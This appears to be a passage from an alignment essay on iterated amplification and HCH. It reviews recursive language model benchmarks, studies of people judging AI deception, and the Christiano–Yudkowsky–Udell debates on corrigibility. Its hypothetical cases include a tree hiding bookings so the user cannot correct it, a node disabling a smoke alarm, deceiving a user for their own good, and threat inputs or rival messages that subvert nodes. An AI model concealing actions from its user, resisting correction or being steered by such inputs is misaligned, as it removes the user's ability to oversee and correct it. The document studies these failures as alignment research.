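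The main tests used GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. This table gives the scores out of 100. "Code only" means the model could write code to explore the input but couldn't call other models.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only | One level of calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
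| Answer questions about a body of software | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Label nearly every line of a text and combine the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Find all pairs of lines that fit a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents task because the documents didn't fit into its input. Most of the improvement on that task came from exploring them with code, and calling other models added only four points. An ordinary coding agent that could read the documents from a file scored 94, slightly better than any recursive version. On the pairs task, by contrast, calling other models added 32 points, and each extra level raised the score. Rohin's argument depends on this kind of steady improvement with size, but the test had only 20 questions and the tree stopped three levels below the root.

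The difference between the tasks makes sense, because finding the pairs requires a model to label each line by its meaning and then compare the labels. It can usually label one line without reading the others, so little is lost when another model does it separately. A question about software may depend on how several files work together. On the software questions, the third level of calls brought the score back down to where it was with code only. With the open model Qwen3-Coder at every level instead, one level of calls lowered the score on these questions from 66 to 56.

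These models also have more freedom than nodes in a plain tree. The root model can use code to look at any part of the input, so it can go back for context if it detects that some is missing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design, closer to HCH, in which a model working on a subproblem reads only the text for that subproblem and returns only its answer to the model that called it.

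### Giving people parts of a question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether a person and a model could judge answers better together than either could alone. In one of their methods, GPT-5-mini broke a question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered each one, and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and could also change its other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

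They used this method on 191 questions where the model was least sure of itself, and reported results for 122 of them. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for people working without help on questions about long stories, 18 points higher on very hard academic questions, and 10 points higher on facts that people could look up. It was 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each figure is based on few questions. The 191 included only about 30 on long stories and 15 from GPQA, before the researchers set some aside for calibration. When they combined the method with the model's own answers across a full test set of 952 questions, accuracy was 69.2 per cent, against 68.9 for the model alone.

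Human help accounted for almost none of the improvement on long stories. An appendix to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that the model passed people about one subtask for every 20 questions, and attributes the gain to the subtasks focusing the model's attention.

On three sets of questions about deception, the method scored zero. The task was to decide whether an AI system was behaving deceptively, but GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the surface content, such as gardening advice if the conversation was about gardening. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the AI was acting suspiciously, so nobody considered it. This is a worse loss than a misread idiom, because the people doing the work never learned its purpose. People can be good at this task when they see the whole conversation. On one of the three sets, unaided people were right 83 per cent of the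 time across the full test set, slightly more often than the model.

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published a larger study with a revised method, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The model now wrote out the overall aim and how each subtask served it, and could divide a subtask again if the answers so far weren't good enough. The study covered 3,957 questions and 416 people, and took the majority view of three people as the human answer. With subtasks from Google's Gemini model, human accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, so people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes and the overall gain came from questions it already got right.

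Dividing the questions may not have caused this. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues also tested a method with no subtasks, which showed people three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. With this method, people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by a similar amount, from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. In both cases, people seem to have trusted the model too much. The researchers caution that they compared separate groups of judgments and didn't isolate the effect of either method.

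Anyone who wants people to oversee AI systems can therefore miss the more important result by looking only at the average. People assessing detailed plans that an AI agent shouldn't carry out recognised 89.7 per cent of them as unsafe when unaided, and 84.9 per cent when given the subtasks.

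## Working out what a user wants, then acting on it

A tree that misreads an idiom or leaves a bug in a program has done its job badly, but it isn't working against its user. In Christiano's example of how a tree could start working against its user, a node asks two questions that any considerate assistant might ask. To decide what to do for the user, it asks one copy "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to that description, and acts on the reply. As Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the resulting action is optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, and the model could be wrong.

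### Ten bookings

Suppose a freelance designer asks the tree to handle her bookings for next month. Some copies read her old messages and report that she wants to earn as much as possible. They miss that her father has fallen ill and that she would now give up some work to be with him. Ten clients have each offered her a job worth £1,000. Other copies compare two ways of handling the offers by how much she would earn:

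- Accept all ten jobs and tell her immediately. From her calendar, the copies predict that she will cancel four of them, which leaves £6,000.
- Accept all ten jobs and tell her after the deadline for cancelling. She will earn £10,000.

One group of copies described the designer's values as well as they could, and another made an accurate prediction. Whoever compares the totals then picks the larger one, £10,000, which is the right answer to the question they received. Nobody in the tree wanted to hide anything from the designer, but the tree now recommends hiding the bookings from her because her correction would lower the score.

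In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders put this in general terms. If the user found out that the tree was maximising V\*, its approximation of their real values V, they would try to correct it, and the correction would do worse by V\*. A tree that can predict this therefore has a reason not to tell them. He thought this problem arose when the copies choosing the plan had a better model of the user than the copies describing the user's values. That was the case with the designer, because the copies who predicted her cancellations had noticed something the others had missed. He suggested that splitting the two jobs might be acceptable if the copies describing the values had a model at least as good as the planners', or if the planners settled for a decent plan instead of searching hard for the best one.

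Christiano didn't think either change would be enough. He said that choosing the best behaviour according to a description of someone's values would never be "robustly corrigible", even with a very good description and very mild optimisation. In the discussion, he also imagined someone giving an AI system an indirect definition of their long-term values, which the system then pursues effectively. It would probably take power away from that person in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep them safer. Christiano would call this system aligned but not corrigible. Likewise, a better description of the designer's values might fix next month's bookings, but the system would still give no weight to her ability to interfere unless the description happened to include it.

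### Treating the description as a guess

Christiano's fix is that once the node has the description, it should ask what to do given that V is its best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to V. He called this "a totally different question". Treating V as a guess rather than as settled means that what the user says could improve on it, so it may be worth finding out more before acting.

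Suppose the copies think there is an 80 per cent chance that the designer wants the four extra jobs, which would then be worth £4,000 to her. There is a 20 per cent chance, they think, that she would rather be with her father, in which case having to do the jobs would be as bad for her as losing £8,000. If they book the jobs without asking, the average result is 0.8 × £4,000 − 0.2 × £8,000 = £1,600. If they ask first, she takes the jobs only if she wants them, so the average is 0.8 × £4,000 = £3,200. Asking therefore raises the average by £1,600 and takes a minute of her time.

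Wei Dai had assumed that the original example already included this kind of uncertainty, because leaving it out seemed "too obvious a mistake". He guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers had also been confused. Christiano replied that uncertainty about V isn't enough, and that the node also has to keep track of V being supposed to be the user's values, because that makes the user's answer good evidence about V.

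Even then, asking can lose its value. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, from 2022, compares an uncertain AI system to someone who has to follow instructions in a sealed envelope. The system guesses that the instructions are to make paperclips, and it stops when the person who wrote them says the guess is wrong. The objection known as fully updated deference is that this works only while the system has something left to learn. If the copies handling the designer's bookings put the chance of being wrong at 1 per cent instead of 20, asking is worth only £80. If they are certain, they will see no value in asking, even though they may be wrong.

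So the repair can't rest on uncertainty alone. Christiano wanted a node to work backwards from V to a plan and to refuse any step that would weaken the user's control. If the node starts planning to keep "this meddlesome human" from stopping it, it should recognize the step as bad and refuse it, however confident it is about V.

Wei Dai also asked whether the people in the tree would need a proper theory of value before they could represent a guess like V. Christiano thought they could improvise. One of them might write that in certain situations the user mostly cares about one thing, but this could change if the system could influence some other thing. Each part of the sentence would stand for a large tree of further messages, including the facts that might change the user's mind. Christiano expected the system to make these notes more formal over time, as people do with their own ideas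 about value.

Wei Dai worried that without a theory, nobody would know the limits of an improvised method, so the system might not realise when it should admit ignorance. Christiano agreed that recognising your own mistakes can be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error like overconfidence. The disagreement matters for the repair because overconfidence would stop the copies from asking the designer about her bookings.

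### Making toast

Every later split of the task also has to preserve the aim of remaining correctable. In Christiano's example, a node that wants to make the user some toast should ask for the fastest way to do so corrigibly, or perhaps for the fastest way together with its pros and cons, but never for the fastest way alone.

The fastest way to make toast might involve disabling the smoke alarm, because otherwise the user would come into the kitchen and turn down the grill. A copy who knows only that somebody wants toast quickly could suggest this in good faith. Christiano wanted the copies to work out the pros and cons of a method while devising it. A copy who saw only the finished instructions would have to work out why they included disabling the alarm.

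Christiano concluded that corrigibility has to be part of an AI system's reasoning as well as its goal, so adding "and stay correctable" to the description of the user's values at the top of the tree wouldn't be enough. In earlier work, he had proposed defining a system's goal indirectly, roughly as whatever a person would decide after reflecting for a very long time. He believed the right version of this goal would favour corrigible behaviour. But the system has to reason about what the goal implies, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it will behave well while it does so.

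Christiano expected that a tree that did everything corrigibly would need more nodes to perform as well as one that didn't, though he hoped the trained model would be only slightly less efficient. It looked feasible to him for a tree to do all of its optimisation this way, but he was about as uncertain of that as he was of iterated amplification in general. He mentioned that some bad optimisation might be left in the tree and removed after training, but didn't know whether that would work.

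He also admitted that he didn't know exactly what a node should do to be corrigible, and suspected that people had misunderstood even his repaired question. He thought the people in the tree need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid questions that start them, which takes more than being sensible. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, he thought, but his optimism depended mainly on researchers developing a better theory.

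A consultant with 15 minutes could easily miss the danger in a question about the fastest way to make toast, because the question looks harmless. A manual like the one Saunders proposed could list questions to avoid, but its writers would first have to know which ones are dangerous. Saunders listed this among the hard problems researchers would have to solve before using iterated amplification with low-bandwidth overseers.

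### Running a program one step at a time

Wei Dai found it strange to call a system unaligned if it was only doing what an aligned person would do under the same misunderstanding. Christiano replied that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He said that a long computation he carried out himself could be unaligned for the same reason, even though he was aligned. For instance, someone playing chess against a child could follow the rules of a chess program with pencil and paper. The rules would produce moves meant to win, even if the person wanted the child to win.

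*Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows how a tree can do this with a huge range of programs. Hubinger's proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a long tape divided into squares, with a symbol in each, and a head that reads one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table of rules gives, for each state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. A tree can run the machine as follows:

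1. The root works out a number of steps by which the machine must have finished, and asks what state it will be in then.
2. A node that gets a question about step 50 asks other copies for the state and symbol at step 49, and for the symbols in the squares on either side of the head.
3. It looks up the rule and returns the new state and the symbol now under the head.
4. The questions go back one step at a time, until they reach nodes that only have to give the starting state and a blank symbol.

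Similar questions recover the symbols in squares further away. The root answers yes or no according to the machine's final state. Each node has read a few symbols and applied one rule. If the program searches for the plan that scores highest by V\*, the nodes will have carried out that search correctly without knowing it.

Nobody expects people to work like this. The number of nodes more than doubles with every step of the program, so even 100 steps would take over 10³⁰ nodes. But people don't have to simulate a computer to run a program. Listing some plans, scoring them and keeping the best one is also a program, and a handful of people can run it on the designer's bookings.

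### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this problem central to his case against iterated amplification. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) sets out his objections, interspersed with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky warns that he may be criticising a caricature of the plan. He starts with the point that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned, which he expects Christiano to accept.

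Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The replies are so good that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can, even though the person doesn't. The person is still "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders", because they don't know which symbols are about food. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, someone's good intentions can guide only the things they understand. If a tree understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions can't guide what the tree does with that understanding.

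In an earlier conversation, Christiano described a large group of people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other members, with nobody understanding the whole system. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with copies of someone who knows arithmetic, is bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and stops existing at the end of that day. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the network's settings change, without writing out the enormous table of all that information. He chose this example because it has no simple everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any metaphor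 could explain Hessian-free optimisation to someone without calculus well enough for them to use it in a design. Even if such a metaphor exists, someone without calculus is very unlikely to come up with it.

The copies might still produce the method by following the steps of a powerful program. But Yudkowsky says each copy would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". Letting the copies break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help. They couldn't tell whether the program was using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil, because they wouldn't understand the method or the reasoning that used it.

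Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, agreed that an exact imitation of him would be just as aligned, and thought that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things" if its members lived long enough. But training needs many examples of people at work, so each imitated person can run for only about a day. Yudkowsky also understood that the early models would be less capable than Christiano, and perhaps than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

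A reader suggested that a tree could limit its failures the way ordinary companies do. Companies usually go only moderately wrong, partly because their executives have a rough idea of the whole, and consultants near the root could have a similar overview. However, executives spend years forming that overview and can visit a department when something looks odd, whereas the consultant at the root has only a few minutes and a set of short answers.

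Yudkowsky also questioned how the tree could measure its own improvement. Christiano compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo, which searches through possible Go moves and then trains a network to predict what the search will find. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo has an outside standard because the rules of Go determine who has won. He contrasted it with a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to produce the first one's conclusions immediately, then repeat the process. But they would have only the original network's evaluation of its own moves, and if running it for longer stopped helping, the training would stop helping too.

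Christiano agreed that a tree can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a serious objection because he believed people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

### The missing premise

Christiano also accepted Yudkowsky's main point. He agreed that aligned people can carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". But he said he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. In his view, misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens". It comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as the search for the highest-earning way to handle the designer's bookings. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat.

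One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed these pressures, when even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employer's. Christiano replied that this was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have achieved it. He was still struggling with several sources of these pressures, including answers that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, and optimisation that people do deliberately to stay competitive but may not be able to align.

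Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thinks that a tree is corrigible just because its nodes are corrigible and treat one another's requests in good faith. Yudkowsky doubts that each node would return whatever helps its parent most, because he doesn't think a node can judge this when it doesn't understand the work. Christiano keeps that idea and adds the premise that no node asks a question that sets off harmful optimisation. For this premise to hold, the nodes would need to recognise a bad question when they were about to ask one, but they wouldn't all need to understand Hessian-free optimisation.

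Yudkowsky's argument shows that something like this premise is necessary, but not that it must be false. Christiano thought their real disagreement was about how far people can split up difficult thinking. A tree limited to safe questions is useful only if those questions are enough to solve hard problems.

Another commenter under *Challenges* thought that this made the people's good intentions irrelevant. If they only have to carry out their tasks faithfully, safety depends entirely on the strategy for combining their work, and finding a safe strategy could be as hard as the original alignment problem, which the commenter called "passing the alignment buck". That goes slightly too far, because a well-meaning person can refuse to help disable a smoke alarm even if no one has written a rule about smoke alarms. But good intentions help only if the danger is visible in the question, and the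 person who chose between £6,000 and £10,000 had nothing to object to.

### Ten minutes, a week or a year

How much each person can understand depends on how long they have. A participant in the same thread doubted that a tree could safely work out how to copy a human brain into a computer, a problem they thought would take a good scientist at least a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who thought for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist with a year. The participant conceded they probably could, but didn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless the scientists became human transistors.

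The participant compared this to generations of alchemists, who each had to spend part of their lives learning what earlier alchemists knew. A scientist with a week might need a day or two to catch up and could spend the rest making progress. A scientist with ten minutes would have no time left, and the knowledge would exist only in the system as a whole. Ought's relay players had the same problem when they spent entire turns reading notes.

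Christiano's answer was to split the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two conditions, a different person can be responsible for each condition. He argued that this would work for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, which Yudkowsky had used as an example in an earlier discussion. Intuition helps a mathematician reach conclusions quickly, but a large enough tree could reach them slowly by applying the formal rules.

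This answers the doubt about ability well, but it makes the problem of good intentions worse. Christiano acknowledged that people who only manipulate symbols may not be able to tell whether a theory is just making predictions or is itself pursuing a goal. He hoped other nodes could find out by inspecting the theory's reasoning, but they could do so only if people can split the inspection into small pieces too.

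Christiano wanted to test how far people can split such work. He didn't propose using Hessian-free optimisation for the test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. But in the comments he said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up a similar task without acting as human transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When somebody checked two years later, there weren't any. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions but admitted that the progress had been much slower than he had hoped. He said that another year without much improvement should count as further evidence against his prediction.

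## A search that returns a threat

In the bookings example, everyone in the tree was still trying to help the designer. A node can also stop trying because of something it reads. In a 2022 paper on HCH, David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student moving into alignment research, collected ways this could happen. In his most disturbing case, a researcher at one node has written formal models of some part of the world that are precise enough for a computer to reason from. As a sensible precaution, he runs an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check whether the models have bad consequences he hasn't thought of.

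The program returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him living his life up to this moment, and will torture forever any copy that also fails to act that way. He checks the proof and finds no mistake. Udell expects him to give in unless he is "very, horrifically brave".

Nobody has produced a threat like this, and Udell doesn't claim to know that one is possible, but he argues that a very large search needs to find only one.

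### Why a careful person might give in

The threat depends on the copies having lived the same life as the researcher. Each would remember what he remembers and see the same proof, so he can't tell whether he is the original. If the proof is about 999 copies, he may reason that he has only one chance in 1,000 of being the original and is probably about to be tortured. Even if he rejects this reasoning, he may want to spare the copies.

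A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and here the assumptions come from the researcher's models. If one of them is false, the threat may be empty. But he has 15 minutes to find the false assumption, and he might give in without being convinced. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the threat is real, he has to weigh that against giving one bad answer to a question whose purpose he may not know. He could also panic. In 2016, Christiano imagined someone freaking out over a thought experiment about simulations and torture, and giving an irrational answer.

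The researcher does have a good reason to refuse, since nobody gains by threatening someone who predictably never gives in. But he would have to stick to this policy while believing that he may be one of the copies.

Suppose the researcher's parent had asked him whether a new controller for a power grid has any hidden dangers, and the threat requires him to approve it. He replies that he found none. The parent sees only this reply, not the proof, and has good reason to trust a copy of themselves. A critic of iterated amplification pointed out that those who summarise information and predict outcomes for a person can push that person towards any decision through their phrasing. The researcher could report the threat instead, but then his parent would have to read it too.

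### How dangerous Udell thinks such inputs are

Udell discusses three kinds of input that could turn a node against its user, and ideological arguments worry him least. Political manifestos have led readers to give up their old aims and fight for new ones, and he doesn't rule out that 280 characters could do the same to somebody. But designers can choose a person who isn't easily swayed, warn them about such arguments, and have them work in a serious frame of mind. With these precautions, he finds it implausible that ideology would be an intractable problem. A commenter replied that a short message only has to get the parent to ask for more.

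Credible threats worry Udell more, because they might work on a thoughtful person who has been on guard from the start. He then generalises from both cases to any text a node could receive. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 280-character messages. Almost all are nonsense, but Udell believes some would change a person's goals, perhaps without meaning anything, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. He argues that evolution didn't design human brains to be secure, and that people have come across only a tiny fraction of possible messages.

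This argument gives reasonable grounds for thinking that such messages exist, but little evidence about whether anyone would find them. A computer that tried a trillion random messages every second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10²⁹, a negligible part of the total. The danger comes from searches with a goal. For example, a program that looks for the text a person will approve of most strongly may find text that exploits a weakness in their judgment. Christiano gave this as a reason to expect trouble from systems that optimise hard for human approval.

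Udell does not quantify any of these risks. He concludes that they are real but manageable, as long as designers accept a tree that is slower and does not explore some subjects.

### People and search programs

Udell expects people to come across such inputs far less often than search programs do. People have been thinking and arguing for thousands of years and have produced few texts that reliably turn careful readers against their own goals, so human thought seems to be an inefficient way of finding them. We have no similar record for programs that search through possible computations, and their searches may include things no person would think of. He compares this to reading books, since you are much more likely to be converted by a book that somebody chose in order to convert you than by one picked at random from a library.

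The historical record is fairly reassuring about a tree of 1,111,111 nodes. Such a tree does 139 working years of thinking, roughly the careers of four academics, and universities have employed far more academics than that without anyone reporting a proof like the one in Udell's example. The record is much less reassuring about the tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents in the argument about bureaucracies, which would do more thinking than everyone who has ever lived. Udell also notes that people in a tree would consider a much wider range of questions than people normally do. The record provides almost no evidence about a tree whose members use powerful search programs, as the researcher did.

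For this reason, Udell would give the nodes a rulebook that forbids unconstrained searches, and have other nodes review their transcripts. But the nodes could still run such a search by hand, as they did with the designer's bookings. In another discussion, a commenter defended HCH as "just a bunch of humans" who could be told not to run arbitrary programs. Someone replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do.

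### One in a million, a million times

Even a very rare failure becomes likely in a big enough tree. Suppose each node independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted. This is 32 times Christiano's rate of one bad day in a million, since an eight-hour day has room for 32 people to work 15 minutes each. The chance that a tree of 1,111,111 nodes contains at least one corrupted node is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹¹¹¹¹¹¹, or about 0.67. It would be about 0.11 with one level fewer and over 0.9999 with one level more.

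This differs from the chance that the user gets a bad answer, because a corrupted node is most likely to be on the bottom level, where it controls one small answer, and its parent may notice that the answer doesn't fit with the others. But a single false report about the power grid could still give the user a bad answer if nobody else checks that part of the design.

An obvious remedy is to give every question to three copies and take the majority answer. The vote then goes wrong only when at least two copies fail. If the copies fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. Across 1,111,111 votes, the chance that even one goes wrong is about one in 300,000.

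Suppose instead that one question in a million leads to a proof like the researcher's, and that the proof corrupts anyone who reads it. All three copies run the same search, read the same proof and approve the controller. Voting therefore leaves the chance of at least one corrupted answer in the tree at 0.67. It may even make things worse, because the parent has less reason to doubt three people who agree.

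Christiano calls the first problem reliability amplification, which means combining people who occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. The second problem, security amplification, is to make it harder to find an input that causes the group to fail. A commenter on his post about reliability pointed out that a method for solving the first problem can make the second worse. For example, if a question has a 60 per cent chance of corrupting each copy, a majority vote of three raises the failure rate to 64.8 per cent.

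### What voting needs

Voting is simplest when there is one right answer. Three copies who multiply 351 by 5019 should all get 1,761,669. But three copies who advise a user about her career will write three different replies, so there may be no majority. Christiano's version therefore has three copies talk for a while and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes.

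If one copy is corrupted, the scheme helps only when the other two are better than chance at recognising good proposals. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting may never get the failure rate below 1 per cent. The scheme also assumes that the copies are about equally capable, because a much cleverer corrupted copy could mislead the others. Discussing proposals also leaves the copies less time to work on the question.

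*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* makes the more general point that repeated checks can make errors rare if each check accepts good answers more often than bad ones and different checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. It cites the paper on MAKER, a system in which language models completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. The example tree has about a million nodes, so random errors needn't rule out a large tree. But MAKER worked on tasks where a program could verify the results, and no program can verify whether a node has given honest advice. Shared mistakes become the main obstacle when language models do the checking, and the problem is extreme in a tree made of copies of one person.

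Using different people would help with inputs that affect only some of them, but less with a threat that could frighten almost anyone.

### Splitting up the threat

Christiano hoped to get security by dividing an input so that no single copy has to take in the dangerous whole. Some evidence from language models suggests that dividing work can stop an attack. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model acting as a judge grades less accurately when it makes more decisions at once, even with the same budget for each decision. An attacker can exploit this through how they present the material. Splitting the decisions into smaller groups made the judge more accurate and harder to exploit.

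That attack works because the judge has too much to do, but the researcher's proof could work even on someone with nothing else to read. Ten copies could each check a tenth of it without learning what it was about, and if they found an invalid step, the threat would fail. If they found none, somebody would still have to read the conclusion and decide what to do, and they would have even more reason to believe it.

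Christiano discussed a similar difficulty with arguments that convince people more than they should. Such an argument might still seem convincing when people examine how they evaluated it, and again when they examine that evaluation. He wasn't sure whether to call this a vulnerability, because an argument that passes every such test may deserve to convince people. That is a good reply for most arguments, but a threat can be credible and still make someone betray the user, so better reasoning alone might not protect the tree.

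### Rivals outside the tree

Udell's confidence in human thinking also assumes that nobody outside the tree is searching for dangerous inputs to give it. Wei Dai asked him about rivals such as misaligned AI systems. A rival could run the kind of search that the tree avoids, looking for a message that seems innocuous but leads some node to write a harmful question. For example, the rival might publish a report on power grids with a harmless-looking list of assumptions. One node copies these into a formal model, another asks what follows from them, and the theorem prover finds the threat. A rival's involvement would also explain who was making the threat and what they wanted.

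The attacker might not have to corrupt any of the consultants. An input might steer the tree through a series of ordinary subquestions that together carry out the attacker's program. In a separate discussion of Christiano's scheme, a commenter compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which the attacker takes control of the order in which pieces of a program's existing code run, and makes them do something the programmer never intended.

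Udell replied that he was picturing a world in which no adversary with AI help could reach HCH yet. He wanted the tree to withstand what it might find in its own research, not a deliberate attack. That goal is coherent for an isolated research assistant, but it is hard to combine with Christiano's plan for making up for lost skills, in which the tree consults dictionaries, databases and human experts. Anyone who can change the outside material it reads can send it a message.

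Wei Dai also asked what would happen if a rival asked the tree's users directly about threats or bargaining. Udell wanted nodes to refuse questions in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, because such questions might lead to threats. The users would then have to answer without the tree's help. Udell admitted this worried him, since finishing alignment work might require a fair amount of decision theory. He hoped the tree could avoid the most dangerous parts, as human researchers have tried to do, but called his answer inadequate.

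### Misleading the user for their own good

A tree could also deceive its user without any threat or attack. A commenter on Udell's paper imagined a user asking for the capital of France when the person in the tree knows the world will end unless the reply is "42". Someone who cares about the user would reply "42", and so would a tree that imitates them perfectly. In less artificial cases, the person might deceive the user because they believe the user is about to do something terrible and there isn't time to change the user's mind honestly.

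Udell argued that if the chosen person wouldn't deliberately mislead us, the tree wouldn't either. The commenter compared this to assuming that someone will behave the same way after receiving a trillion dollars. A person's values may stay the same while the best way to act on them changes completely. Someone who would never lie to win an argument might lie to save a million lives, and a tree that can do centuries of research may find many more opportunities to save lives than one person would.

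Joe Collman made the same argument in a 2021 discussion with the alignment researchers Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah. He asked why the tree would answer a question about whether it likes bananas if it could greatly improve the world by telling the user something important. Garrabrant thought most nodes would correctly believe that following instructions was the best way to help, because a node that gets a small chemistry problem and works on something grander only adds noise. Another participant, Donald Hobson, added that if the chemistry is part of a larger effort, other copies are already working on the grander problems.

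That works for a node deep in a tree that is already doing something worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why the root should answer a trivial question when it could use its reply for something more important. Shah proposed choosing a different person, one who tries to do what the user wants instead of whatever would be best for the world. Collman doubted that anyone would stay like this after enough reflection. He expected almost everybody to come to judge actions by their consequences, and to see what is lost with every delay. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars out of our reach every second.

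Collman's prediction about what people would conclude is speculative, and a consultant with 15 minutes may never reflect that far. But if he is right, voting wouldn't help, because the copies would agree that misleading the user was the kindest thing to do. The same kindness could make a threat more effective if the threat were aimed at other people rather than the researcher.

Udell replied to the commenter that the tree could be a meek research assistant that works on whatever question it is asked, even a poor one. Its users could then build a wiser system with its help. The commenter had no objection to such an assistant but didn't see how imitation would produce it. Udell's case for trusting the tree was that it does what a good person would do. If we want it to answer the question about France even when a good person would reply "42", we are asking it not to imitate that person, and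 we need another argument that it is safe. Checking that every reply stays on topic wouldn't ensure safety either, because someone who believed that only "42" could save the world would look for a way to get the number into an answer about Paris.

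## Answers that get themselves passed on

A copy at the bottom of the tree who has something vital to tell the user can only tell their parent, who then decides whether to repeat it. When Wei Dai asked for an example in the comments on Wentworth's post about bureaucracies, Wentworth used this to explain how a tree of well-meaning people could still go wrong. In his example, a copy far down the tree ignores their task and replies that the person at the top "urgently needs to know X", followed by an argument.

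Suppose the user asks whether a new power grid controller is safe, and a node on the bottom level only has to look up how much current a cable can carry. Instead, it replies that the user must hear at once that grids run by software always collapse within ten years. Its parent expected a number, so the message goes further only if the parent decides that it matters more than the cable and repeats it persuasively enough for the next copy to do the same. In the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, five parents in a row have to do this before the root sees the message.

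The bottom level has a million nodes, so even unlikely messages can appear there. Suppose 100 of the nodes write an urgent message. Parents pass on 99 of these messages a tenth of the time, but one is so compelling that they pass it on nine times out of ten. A message must be passed on five times to reach the root. On average, 99 × 0.1⁵ (about 0.001) of the ordinary messages get there, compared with 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) of the compelling one. The compelling message is 1 per cent of the urgent messages written, but 99.8 per cent of those expected to reach the root.

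Wentworth argues that compelling messages get selected even if none of the copies go looking for them, because several messages reach the same node on the way up and somebody has to choose which to pass on. A bigger tree can make this worse. Each extra level has ten times as many nodes that might write an urgent message, but each message needs only one more parent to repeat it. So if parents repeat a certain kind of message more than one time in ten, adding levels increases the number that reach the root.

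Being true helps a message get passed on only if parents can check it, and they have just 15 minutes. It may help more if the message sounds too urgent to check, or if it is about the user's whole project, which a parent who sees only one fragment can't judge. Wentworth added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that this probably makes their claims spread further.

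If designers told parents to throw away anything off topic, a node that had found a real danger in the controller would have no way to warn anyone. The rule would also conflict with Christiano's idea of a corrigible node, which includes volunteering useful information.

### Selection without bad intentions

Christiano had described the general problem several years earlier. A large group puts selection pressure on the patterns that spread through it, and he warned that these patterns "may themselves become powerful incorrigible consequentialists". A consequentialist here is something that chooses its actions for their results.

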